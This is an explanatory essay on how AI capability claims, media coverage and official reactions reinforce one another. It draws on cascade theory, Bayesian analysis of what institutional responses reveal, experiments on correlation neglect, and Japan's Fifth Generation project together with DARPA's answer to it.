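# Feedback loops between AI capability claims, public urgency and institutional attention

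## How a capability claim, public urgency and official attention feed one another

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a particular thing, under conditions that the speaker states or leaves the audience to assume. Companies make such claims when they launch products, researchers when they publish test results, and critics when they warn of a danger. In response, newspapers cover the claim, investors trade shares, and legislators hold hearings. Institutional attention is a reaction from a body with authority or money, such as a government, a central bank or a large fund. A feedback loop forms when people then treat the reaction as evidence that the claim is true.

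In a hypothetical case, a company announces that its new model can take over the control system of a city waterworks without human help. The company mentions in an appendix that the model did this in a simulation, using a flaw that engineers had known about for years. News programmes report the announcement, and residents want to know what somebody is doing about it. The interior minister, who knows only what was in the news, calls the heads of the water companies to an emergency meeting. A week later, a columnist argues that the ministry would hardly have called the meeting if the claim were false, and the company's sales staff add a photograph of the meeting to their slides for investors. Far more people now believe the claim than on the first day, although nobody has tested the model again.

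The claim may still be true, and the model might get into a well-kept waterworks too. The meeting isn't evidence either way, because the minister would have called it whether or not the claim was true. She may have been right to call it, since even a small chance of poisoned water justifies a meeting. If she had seen a confidential test, the meeting could be evidence for outsiders, but how strong it was would depend on how likely she was to call the meeting if the test had gone the other way.

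Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, describes the wider pattern as a cycle in which technical development, media coverage, public perception and regulation shape one another and together produce a society's shared idea of what a technology can do. Thais argues this from examples and does not measure the strength of each link. Several older literatures bear on what drives each link.

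### The wording of the claim

The effect of a capability claim depends heavily on how people outside the laboratory understand it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines terms such as "agent", "reasoning", "hallucination" and "alignment", each of which has a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. Polysemy, where a word has several related meanings, is common. The paper calls it strategic when a speaker benefits from both meanings at once, and introduces the word "glosslighting" for evoking the everyday sense while keeping the technical sense to fall back on.

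LaCroix and colleagues give the word "reasoning" as an example. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", an influential paper on the technique, leaves open whether the network is "actually reasoning", despite its title. LaCroix and colleagues do not accuse such researchers of lying, because they count a usage as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and the surrounding institutions reward it, whatever the speaker intends.

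All sciences borrow common words, as the three authors grant, and the everyday sense sometimes fits. A program that plans a task and carries it out is an agent in a fairly ordinary sense of the word. Only a test of the system can show whether the broad reading of a claim is wrong. In the invented case, though, the double meaning affects how people understand the claim before any test takes place. The public hears "a waterworks" and thinks of its own, while the company can point a sceptic to the appendix.

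Urgency comes partly from the time limits that people attach to a claim. In the theoretical paper *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes hype as discourse that creates the impression of a closing window, so that investors and officials act for fear of missing out. He uses "deep hype" only for promises of a transformed civilisation that are too distant or too vague to check now. His main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do every intellectual task that a human can. Such a promise can attract attention and money for years because it has no date by which it must come true. However, Belsunces Gonçalves treats AGI as a fiction from the outset, so his argument cannot show whether a particular system is getting closer to it.

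Journalists pass the claim on, and have reasons to do so quickly. In an interview for *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), the political scientist Jascha Bareis described a reporter who sees a large statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants readers to click, and so amplifies it. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist, told Hendrix that many of her colleagues work as "stenographers". Pessimistic claims spread at least as well as optimistic ones. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat (2022) begins by asking why pessimistic stories about AI and disruption did so well.

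### Cascades: learning from others and fearing them

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied a similar process in the regulation of pollution and food in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They start from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. An availability cascade begins when somebody voices a belief and others respond to it. Their responses make the belief more prominent, which makes it seem more plausible to the next person. People take part in this process for two different reasons.

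One motive for adopting other people's beliefs is the wish to know what is true. In an informational cascade, people with little information of their own adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of five acquaintances judging whether a waste dump is dangerous. Ames signals that it is. Barr has doubts but believes it because Ames does. Cotton would have laughed at the idea but takes it seriously because two people already believe it. Douglas sees three believers and agrees without further thought, and Entin concludes that so many friends cannot all be mistaken. All five now believe the dump is dangerous, based on at most one person's information. Each acted reasonably, since following better-informed people is often the easiest way to learn. But a small shock can overturn a belief that spreads this way, because so little information supports it.

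The other motive is the wish for approval. In a reputational cascade, people voice a belief or hide their doubts to gain credit or avoid blame, whatever they think in private. Officials are especially exposed to this pressure. Kuran and Sunstein describe an official who considers a chemical spill harmless but slants her public statements in case the spill later looks serious and she looks careless. They call this reputational insurance. A legislator who privately finds the waterworks story overblown has the same reason to stay quiet, since people would remember who had dismissed it if a real attack followed.

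Governments can therefore act on beliefs that the responsible officials don't hold. After TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, rumours blamed terrorists. Kuran and Sunstein see indications that the responsible officials did not believe this, but that denying it would have seemed callous. A White House commission proposed extra security within 45 days of its creation, and President Clinton signed most of its recommendations into law, at an estimated direct cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year.

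In a cascade, some people's alarm causes other people's alarm, so similar reactions alone do not show that one took place. Kuran and Sunstein exclude the case in which millions of people see the same event and each independently concludes that there is a danger. The headlines can be identical whether five regulators each examine an AI model and become worried, or one does and the other four become worried after reading about it. Their agreement is informative in the first case because it reflects five judgements, while in the second it reflects something closer to one.

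The two motives usually act together, and some people know how to use them. Kuran and Sunstein call these people availability entrepreneurs: activists, officials, companies or journalists who fix public attention on a chosen problem, interpret it in a chosen way and try to start a cascade that favours their aims. Kuran and Sunstein do not mean the term as an accusation. Many such people sincerely believe in the danger, partly because everyone they know does. Their campaigns can also do good by breaking through apathy about a problem that people recognise privately but do not mention. One example is second-hand smoke. As long as complaining about it makes a person seem prissy, no individual can change matters alone, and it takes a campaign to make the complaint respectable.

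The same process can also lead people to underestimate a danger. If the respectable opinion is that a danger is trivial, people who disagree may keep quiet, their silence makes the danger seem smaller still, and a society can end up ignoring something grave. Kuran and Sunstein discuss this in footnotes and write mostly about scares, but for AI it deserves equal attention. A confident consensus that a model "cannot really" do something may also be a cascade, based on as little information as a scare. Because groups often talk mainly among themselves, opposite cascades can occur at the same time, one among people who fear the technology and another among people who scoff at it.

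### Apples in 1989

The scare over Alar, one of their cases, contains every step of the loop. Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, and about one per cent of it was UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 its maker, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year animal study. Interim results showed no change in tumours among rats and mice given moderate amounts of Alar, but more tumours among rodents given high doses of UDMH. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, extrapolated from these results to children and estimated one case of cancer for roughly every 4,200 preschool children exposed.

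The television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim with a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The NRDC had planned for ordinary consumers to hear the message from many outlets within a short time. Shops and school lunchrooms dropped apples, and Washington State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the evidence and put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but demand had collapsed before it announced the first figure. Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year. Although the EPA had found the risk exaggerated, it then announced that it would seek changes in the law to make suspected carcinogens easier to ban.

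David Rall and Philip Landrigan disputed that this was a false alarm, writing in the *Washington Post* in 1998 that the episode rested on solid science. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge this view in a footnote, and some of the figures in their own account lend it some support. Animal studies of UDMH did raise concern, and the EPA's lowest estimate was above zero, a risk that Kuran and Sunstein themselves call nontrivial. When the apple growers sued the broadcaster, a federal court found that they could not prove the programme's statements false. But a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Most of the dispute is about the size of the hazard, for which the highest estimate was sixty times the lowest.

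The case is also limited as evidence about cascades in general. Kuran and Sunstein rely heavily on one book, by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, for the facts. They also say that they chose their cases to illustrate regulation that followed a cascade rather than sound evidence, and that a reader who disagrees about one case need not reject the theory. That is a reasonable way to choose cases for a theory of how cascades happen, but it means the cases cannot show how often public alarms turn out to be mistaken, which someone facing a new alarm would want to know. Finding a cascade also does not refute the claim that started it, because the cascade explains why people came to agree so quickly, and a true claim can spread in the same way.

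### When a promise becomes a requirement

Cascades explain why people come to believe or repeat a claim, but not why engineers, funders and ministries then feel bound to make it come true. Sociologists of expectations study that second question, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) devoted a journal editorial to their field, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Van Lente (1993) argued in the doctoral thesis *Promising technology*, one of the field's starting points, that promises about a technology turn into requirements, and used the worldwide race to build high-definition television to illustrate the cultural force of technological promise.

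The cycle begins when a general promise attracts interest. Users, funders and regulators turn it into more specific demands, which they use as milestones to judge progress. Depending on the results, the promise then grows, gains qualifications or disappears, and the cycle starts again. Supporters often forgive a gap between promise and performance for some time. Suppose that the company with the waterworks model also promises that its AI can defend such plants. The ministry turns this claim into a requirement for the whole sector by setting a date by which every water company must have an AI defence. A research council offers grants to build one. Rival laboratories, which had no plans in this area, now have to explain to their own backers why they are behind.

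Joly and Le Renard (2021) similarly describe how such promises make the new technology appear necessary, or at least highly desirable, and align the expectations of many actors. Unlike a cascade, this mechanism doesn't require anyone to be convinced, which matters when interpreting official behaviour. A research director who privately doubts the promise may still start a programme, because other laboratories are starting theirs and the money will go to whoever has one. An outsider who counts programmes therefore learns at least as much about competition as about the technology.

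### Critics who repeat the claim, and critics of the word "hype"

Opponents of a technology can also sustain the loop. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, which Belshaw quotes at length in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel argues that many critics accept the boosters' picture of extraordinary change but present the change as bad instead of good. He writes that it is as if they take start-ups' press releases and "cover them with hellscapes". He counts academics among these critics, many of whom have won grants since the 1990s to study the risks of emerging technologies. In Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the hosts extended the idea to predictions of AI catastrophe, which they presented as the kind of thing people say when they are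 selling something.

There is some textual evidence that AI enthusiasts and alarmists share premises. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 prominent English-language texts on AI, most of them from the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It classes 13 as the work of enthusiasts, 10 as the work of "catastrophists", 5 as critical of both, and 3 as mixed. It finds recurring assumptions across the sample, among them that human and machine intelligence can be measured on a common scale and that AI systems act by themselves, which hides the role of the people who build them. The texts were chosen for their influence and coded by close reading, so the numbers describe a selection and not the whole debate. A premise that both camps share may also be correct. A warning that a model can break into a waterworks is a capability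 claim, and needs the same test as a sales claim that it can.

The practice of calling AI claims hype has critics, some of them on the political left. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer agree that exaggeration is everywhere and that rebutting it matters. But they object that the word draws attention to the gap between a sales pitch and a product's performance, and away from what people are doing with the product. They cite the US State Department's use of AI to scan social media posts and cancel visas, and argue that the tool's mistakes do not hinder a policy that aims for large numbers and tries to frighten people into silence. Similarly, an employer can use the threat of replacement by AI to hold down wages even if the AI does the job worse. Their arguments concern power, and they do not defend any capability claim. They take for granted that language models have a poor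 grasp of truth.

Definitions of AI hype differ on whether a claim must be false or only poorly supported. Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that a tool can do something, now or soon, when it cannot. Thais defines it as any claim about performance or capability that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. A true claim that nobody has yet tested well is therefore hype under Thais's definition but not under Blix and Glimmer's. A critic who shows that a claim lacks support and then concludes that the system cannot do the thing has switched from Thais's definition to Blix and Glimmer's. The columnist made the reverse mistake when he treated a reaction, the ministry's meeting, as proof. The critic's mistake is more serious when the tests are old. Several of the limitations that Thais listed in 2024 rest on tests of models from 2022 and 2023, so a reader who repeats the list later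 is making a claim about systems that those tests did not cover.

### The belief loop and the resource loop

In the invented case, attention changed people's beliefs but not the model's abilities. This is the belief loop. But official attention often brings money, staff, computing power and access to data, which can change what the technology is able to do. In this resource loop, a claim can help bring about the capability it describes. *Democracy versus innovation* (Pesch, 2019) describes how promises that raise great expectations are essential for obtaining the resources that make a technology real, and how fulfilling those promises lends legitimacy to new ones.

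Success is not certain. Thais recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving cars almost a solved problem in 2015, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2017 that the vision could be realised right away. Large investments followed, and Musk repeatedly had to qualify his promises. Pesch observes that when a promise fails, its makers can blame a shortage of resources, citing too little money, too much legislation or a society that was not ready. This excuse is hard to deal with because it is sometimes correct. Similarly, if a consensus forms that a line of research leads nowhere and the funders leave, the research's later failure to produce anything is poor evidence that the consensus was right.

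Researchers have better evidence for some of these links than for others. Experiments have shown that other people's opinions influence individuals. In Solomon Asch's experiments, which Kuran and Sunstein cite, people matched the lengths of lines alongside confederates who all gave the same wrong answer. Subjects went along with the obvious error about a third of the time, and much less often when one confederate disagreed with the others. Other experiments found that repetition alone makes a statement seem more likely to be true. These results are about individuals in laboratories. For AI, counting the news stories that begin with a company's announcement would help test the link between claim and coverage, and counting mentions of AI in legislatures would help test the link between coverage and official attention. But a more capable model would raise both counts even without a loop, so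 researchers would also need independent tests of what the model could do at each date. Investment figures are similarly ambiguous. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, according to a figure Thais cites, but investors may have followed one another, the results, or both.

In practice, dates distinguish the belief loop from the resource loop. Suppose the company makes its claim in March, the ministry's attention brings it a large contract, and in December a new model does break into a well-kept waterworks under test. People will say the company was right all along. Running the December test on the March model would check this. If the old model fails, the claim was false when the company made it, and the company used the money to build a different system.

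## How much a reaction can tell an outsider about a capability

The columnist in the waterworks case treated an emergency meeting as proof that an AI model could seize control of a water plant. Bayes' rule, the probability theorem for updating a belief on new evidence, gives a way to work out how much weight the meeting deserved.

The rule is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A reader who thinks a claim 30% likely gives it odds of 3:7. To turn odds back into a probability, she divides the first number by the sum of the two. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

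odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The minister would have called the ministry's meeting in either case, so its ratio is about 1.

### Five reactions to one report

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a company's model can take over a well-kept waterworks without human help. The company then publishes its report. She guesses that a company would publish such a report 80% of the time if its model had the ability and 40% of the time if it did not, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 2. Her odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises her probability to about 46%.

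Within a week, the interior ministry holds its meeting, a parliamentary committee opens an inquiry, an insurer raises its premiums, the financial regulator writes to banks that lend to water companies, and a foreign security agency issues an advisory. What the reader concludes about the capability from these reactions depends on what she thinks the institutions knew.

| What the reader takes into account | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
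|---|---|---|---|
| Her starting view | | 3:7 | 30% |
| The company's report | 2 | 6:7 | 46% |
| The report and five reactions, each counted as new evidence | 2, then 2 five more times | 192:7 | 96% |
| The report and five reactions from bodies that had only read the report | 2, then 1 | 6:7 | 46% |
| The report and five reactions, with one body having run its own test | 2, then 5 | 30:7 | 81% |

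The reader who arrives at 96% has counted the company's report six times. If the five bodies knew only what the company had published, they would have reacted in the same way whether the report was right or wrong, so their reactions give her no new evidence. Philosophers, following Hans Reichenbach, say that the report screens off the reactions from the claim. In symbols, P(claim | report, reactions) = P(claim | report). Similarly, a neighbour's umbrella is evidence of rain only because he may have seen the forecast, so someone who has read the same forecast learns nothing more about the weather from the umbrella.

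The 81% comes from the security agency. Suppose it built its own simulated plant, and that the AI would succeed in breaking in 50% of the time if it had the ability and 10% of the time, through some fault in the set-up, if it did not. A successful break-in then has a likelihood ratio of 5. This assumes that the agency's mistakes were independent of the company's. If the agency had borrowed the company's simulated plant, including the flaw that engineers had known about for years, a second success would add little evidence to the first.

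Screening off also requires that the reader has the same evidence as the people reacting and can judge it equally well, which few people can do. A control engineer who reads the appendix may notice that the company tested an obsolete controller, and someone who has seen only the headline can learn from her reaction. Experts also know about counterevidence that the company left out.

### When a reaction carries private information

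The security agency may not publish its test result, in which case outsiders see only whether it issues an advisory. If it issues one only after a successful break-in, the advisory is as informative as the result. But if newspapers and legislators are pressing the agency to act, it might issue an advisory half the time even after a failed test. The probability of an advisory is then 50% plus half of the remaining 50%, or 75%, if the claim is true, and 10% plus half of the remaining 90%, or 55%, if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.4, down from 5 without the pressure, so an advisory raises the reader's probability that the claim is true only from 46% to 54%.

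"They must know something that we don't" is therefore an incomplete argument. The agency in this example does know something, but an outsider can learn from its behavior only to the extent that it would have behaved differently if it had learned the opposite.

### Why outsiders learn little from a cheap precaution

A sensible official may act on a claim before she believes it, because she acts when the probability of the danger, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the precaution. Suppose a successful attack on the waterworks would do 100 units of damage, and emergency measures that would prevent it cost 2 units. She should take the measures at any probability above 2%, or above 4% if they would prevent only half of the damage.

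From the measures alone, an outsider can infer only that the official thinks the claim has a more than 2% chance of being true. She may still think it 95% likely to be false. A headline that the government "takes the threat seriously" and the company's slide with the photograph of the meeting are accurate whether she believes the claim or doubts it. The same arithmetic applies to precautionary classification, in which a developer or regulator treats a model as dangerous because they cannot rule out the danger.

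With a threshold this low, even private information can fail to reach the public. Suppose the security agency starts from the reader's 46%, tests the model and watches it fail. The failure has a ratio of 50 to 90, about 0.56, which lowers the agency's estimate to 32%. That is still sixteen times the threshold, so the agency recommends the measures. It would also have recommended them after a success, with an estimate of 81%, so an outsider who sees only the recommendation learns nothing about the test result.

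If the measures cost more, say 50, because every plant would have to go back to manual control for months, the threshold is 50%. That lies between 32% and 81%, so the agency acts only if the model broke in, and outsiders can infer the test result from what it does. At a cost of 90, the agency would not act in either case, and outsiders could infer nothing from its inaction. So a costly reaction is informative when the evidence could have changed the decision at that cost.

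A costly precaution shows that an official takes a danger seriously only if she bears the cost herself. Ministers spend public money, and acting can give an official protection from blame, which Kuran and Sunstein called reputational insurance. She may therefore lose nothing overall by taking the precaution, and if so, she will take it however unlikely she thinks the danger is.

### Reluctant witnesses

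Some of those who react to a claim have reason to hope it is false. The association of water companies would have to pay for new defences if the model could break in. It might send its own engineers to examine the system, and publicly concede the point 30% of the time if the claim were true and 3% of the time if it were false. Its concession would then be ten times as likely if the claim were true, and would raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the claim is true from 46% to 90%. A reseller of the company's software, by contrast, might praise the model 90% of the time if the claim were true and 80% of the time if it were false. His praise would raise her estimate only from 46% to 49%.

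Outsiders can easily misjudge what someone hopes for. If the water companies expect the state to pay for the defences and some overdue repairs, they lose little by conceding the danger. A rival AI laboratory loses customers if the claim is true, but may gain investors who now believe in the whole field.

The same reasoning applies to critics. A commentator who has called every AI announcement hype for ten years will probably call this one hype too, so readers should not change their minds much when he does. They should change their minds much more if he examines the system and says it works.

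### Silence and dismissal

People may take the lack of a reaction as a sign that there is nothing to react to. In the example, suppose that the agency tested the model and would have spoken if and only if the model succeeded. It stays silent 50% of the time if the claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false, so its silence lowers the reader's probability from 46% to 32%. If the agency never tested the model, it would be silent in both cases, and the reader's probability should stay at 46%. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that the agency ran the test, the probability should fall to about 40%.

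An outsider can learn about a capability from an agency's silence only if the agency was free to speak. A laboratory may give outside testers access on condition that they keep the results confidential, and those testers will stay silent whatever they find.

If a ministry properly considers a cheap precaution and refuses it, an outsider learns more about its opinion than if it had accepted. Suppose the precaution would cost 2 and prevent a loss of 100. A ministry that weighs the matter and declines must then put the probability of the loss below 2%, which is a confident view. But a ministry may also do nothing because nobody there read the report, or because the relevant budget had run out. Even a confident view is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, so five professors who dismiss the claim after reading the same sceptical essay provide one argument rather than five.

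### Cascades in the laboratory

In ordinary life, an observer can rarely tell what each person knew before joining a consensus, so economists have created informational cascades in experiments, where they control what each participant sees. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had people draw privately from one of two urns without knowing which urn it was. Participants then publicly announced their guesses about the urn, one after another, and were paid if they guessed correctly. When the early guesses agreed, it was rational for later participants to follow them, whatever they had drawn themselves. A cascade formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible.

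A simplified version shows why it is rational to follow earlier guesses. Suppose that two thirds of the balls in urn A are marked A and two thirds of those in urn B are marked B, so each draw favors the matching urn by 2 to 1. The first two people draw an A and guess urn A. The third draws a B. She can work out what the first two drew, and two draws for urn A against one for urn B leave odds of 2 to 1 for urn A, so she guesses urn A. The fourth person knows she would have guessed urn A whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her guess. He and everyone after him are therefore in her position and guess urn A whatever they draw.

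An outsider who hears ten people in a row say "A" has learned the results of only two draws. "A" is 80% likely to be right, so the whole queue is wrong in one such round out of five. If the outsider mistook the answers for ten independent opinions, he would be 99.9% sure. All ten participants acted reasonably and had information of their own, but eight of their answers did not reveal it. This problem is less obvious than five ministries reading the same press report. Even when several regulators have each run a test, one that speaks late may defer to those that spoke earlier, and outsiders then do not learn what its test found.

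Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded participants for conforming, to represent proceedings in which people have an incentive to agree with others' reports. They observed substantial cascades. The conformity version is closer to the position of an official on a joint committee, who may be penalized for dissent as well as error. Urn experiments cannot show how often such cascades happen among regulators, who can ask one another what the evidence was.

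### Double counting in the laboratory

The reader who reached 96% treated reports that share a source as if they were independent, an error economists call correlation neglect. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested for it under conditions that should have made it easy to avoid. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for closer answers. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with one other computer's.

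Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can undo the averaging. In one round, the true number was 10 and the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those four messages gives 9.88, because A's high estimate is in every one. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

The second group was closer to the truth in that round, by luck. Double counting exaggerates the shared source's error, whether that source is too high or too low. In another round the true number was 10,000 and computer A's estimate was far too low, at 2,543. The group with independent estimates gave a median answer of 7,232, and the group with the averages gave 6,200. A source that everybody repeats can make people underestimate as easily as overestimate, which matters for claims that a model "cannot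 really" do something.

The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, in the direction that correlation neglect predicts. On a scale from 0 (handled the shared source correctly) to 1 (ignored the problem entirely), Enke and Zimmermann give medians of 0.05 for the group with independent estimates and 0.68 for the group with the averages. Neglect cost participants about €2.70 each, almost half of what they typically earned for accuracy. When the experimenters tripled the stakes, people spent longer on the problem but did no better. Most people in the second group either corrected fully or didn't correct at all, which the median doesn't show.

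To find the cause, Enke and Zimmermann then reduced the task to two computers and one average. The bias disappeared, though in that version the average was itself the right answer. When they kept the two computers but used three intermediaries instead of one, participants saw four numbers instead of two, and the bias came back even though the task required no extra arithmetic. The bias shrank considerably when the same participants faced both kinds of information in turn and were told to pay attention to which kind they were seeing. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the sums but have trouble noticing that the messages overlap. In a version where participants traded assets, prices rose too high when the shared signal was high and fell too low when it was low, and traders learned little from their losses.

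Unlike newspaper readers, the participants knew how each message came about, saw a diagram of it, and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. People who read about five official reactions to an AI model have to find out on their own that the reactions share a source. The participants were also students estimating numbers for a few euros, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of a ministry with its own analysts. The results apply most directly to the public, who see the reactions from outside.

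### One source repeated, or several

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five psychology experiments on the same error with ordinary prose, each with 240 American adults. In the first, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy and then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that it would continue to improve. A third read one negative article and four positive articles that each cited a different expert. Another third read the same set, except that all four positive articles cited the same expert. The rest read one article on each side.

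Compared with people who read one article on each side, those who saw four experts were 15 points more confident that the economy would improve. Those who saw one expert four times were 13 points more confident, and the 2-point difference between these groups was not statistically significant. People had noticed the repetition, since they could pick the experts' names from a list afterwards. The pattern was similar when the texts were essays by students, who lacked the expertise to check their sources, and when participants had to name the sources before giving a rating.

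In their fourth experiment, they asked people whether articles that cite different sources are more believable than articles that all cite the same one. Half said yes, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred the single source. When those who had said yes then rated the articles, four experts raised their confidence by 20 points and one repeated expert raised it by 14, again without a significant difference. But the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest real difference, and the six-point gap may well be one, so the result is weaker evidence than the word "illusion" suggests.

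People did much better in the last experiment, where articles reported that students had seen a bear on a school campus. When four articles relied on the same student, readers were only 4 points more confident than those who had read one article on each side, while four different witnesses added 23 points. Apparently people discount repetition when they can picture how someone came to know something. Claims about AI models fall somewhere between bear sightings and claims about the economy. People can witness whether a model broke into a simulated plant, but news reports usually present it as a matter of expert opinion.

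Later work partly confirms the result and narrows it. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 American adults judged 60 real claims after reading mock social media posts. For most, it made no difference whether the people who agreed had done so independently, but some found an independent consensus more persuasive. That resembles the split among the Bonn students. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) found in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* that people do take independence into account when they can see why it matters. According to Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, the psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai found that the error shrinks when people learn how the original sources used their evidence.

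### Can repetition be informative?

In defence of their participants, Yousif and colleagues suggest that someone who passes on a claim also vouches for it a little. Journalists are supposed to check an expert before they quote her, so if four of them chose the same one, she may be unusually good, and a reader is sensible to take her more seriously. Even a student who passes on a claim may have picked the source that argued best.

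The defence does not fit the Bonn experiments, where the intermediaries were computers that only averaged two numbers. The participants knew this, and many of them still counted the shared source several times. The defence also does not fit the people who said that different sources are more believable and then gave the repeated source nearly as much credit. It may fit the half who had not said so. A real consensus probably contains some double counting and some reasonable trust in the people who pass a claim on.

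In the waterworks case, the ministry did not vouch for the company's claim, because it was acting on the news. But suppose that engineers at the security agency read the appendix before the agency issued its advisory, and that the agency would have repeated the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader who cannot judge the appendix herself should raise her probability that the claim is true from 46% to 56%. If all five institutions had engineers of the same quality who judged independently, she could raise it as high as 87%. Their judgments would not be independent, however, because all five teams would be reading the same appendix, and an error in the company's description of its simulated plant would mislead them all.

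## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the programmes that answered it, 1981–1992

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced "Fifth Generation Computer Systems", a national project to develop a new kind of computer over about ten years. Engineers classified the four earlier generations by their components, starting with vacuum tubes and transistors. MITI defined the fifth by its function, which would be to process knowledge instead of data.

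The lower layer of the plan was engineering based on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given that Ann is Ben's mother, that Ben is Carl's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can infer that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Harder questions branch into many possibilities, so the planners wanted hardware with many processors to explore the branches at the same time. The upper layer was much more ambitious. Machines would reason from large stores of knowledge, communicate with people in ordinary language, and translate between Japanese and other languages.

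Japan's 1981 announcement was a promise to build machines that did not yet exist. Other countries were alarmed because they read it as a forecast that Japan could build them within ten years, and would do so first. The alarm spread so quickly that *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) already discussed reactions to the project as well as the project itself.

Work began in 1982 at ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo, with about 40 researchers under 35, whom computer companies lent for three years at a time. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The dollar figure assumes about 130 yen to the dollar. When the project started, a dollar bought well over 200 yen, so the same sum would have been less than $270 million.

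Many Japanese thought their industry had relied too heavily on imported science, and the project was partly a response to this concern. But its central ideas were also imported. Logic programming came from researchers in Marseille and London, and some of the ideas for parallel hardware came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### How the forecast reached Congress

The best-known version of the warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Expert systems are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. The book argued that they would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States was in deep trouble unless it organised its own effort. A 1984 article of the same title in *Creative Computing*, a magazine for computer hobbyists, opened with Sun Tzu on knowledge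 in war and noted that Japanese naval officers had memorised his treatise in the Second World War.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history of the programme with which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, answered Japan. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its support, and the historians never got full access to DARPA's records, so they rely heavily on interviews. They write that computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little" while Congress took him for a prophet. In June 1983 he told a House committee that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable. He recommended DARPA, which he compared to MITI, as one of the institutions that could respond.

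Feigenbaum knew the Japanese researchers and had visited them, so his testimony was useful evidence. But DARPA had long funded his research, and he was asking Congress to give DARPA more to do. He would probably have said much the same if the Japanese project had been weaker than he believed, so his testimony was less informative than it sounded.

Some legislators and their staff were already worried before he testified. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to DARPA's director that the agency seemed indifferent to Japan. He pointed to what Japanese companies had done to American carmakers and were doing to chip manufacturers, and said there was every indication that computers would be next. DARPA had asked for $50 million to start its programme, and Battista recommended substantially more. Japan's record was a reasonable ground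 for taking its plan seriously, since it had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and shown that it could turn known technology into cheap, reliable products. But nobody knew how to build the reasoning machines, and success in manufacturing was little evidence of who would find out.

### What DARPA's leaders thought in private

In the autumn of 1981, Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, suggested a large new research programme to the agency's director, Robert Cooper. MITI was presenting its plan around the same time, and Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence. Kahn believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready to advance, and that low funding in the 1970s had left university researchers with unused capacity.

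Over the next two years the proposal kept this technical core, but the stated threat changed. The September 1982 draft justified the spending as competition with Japan. Kahn noted that Japan planned to outspend the United States five to one on general-purpose AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By the May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the stated threat. The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), begins with "certain critical problems in defense". If Japan had been the reason for the programme, its contents would probably have changed when the threat did.

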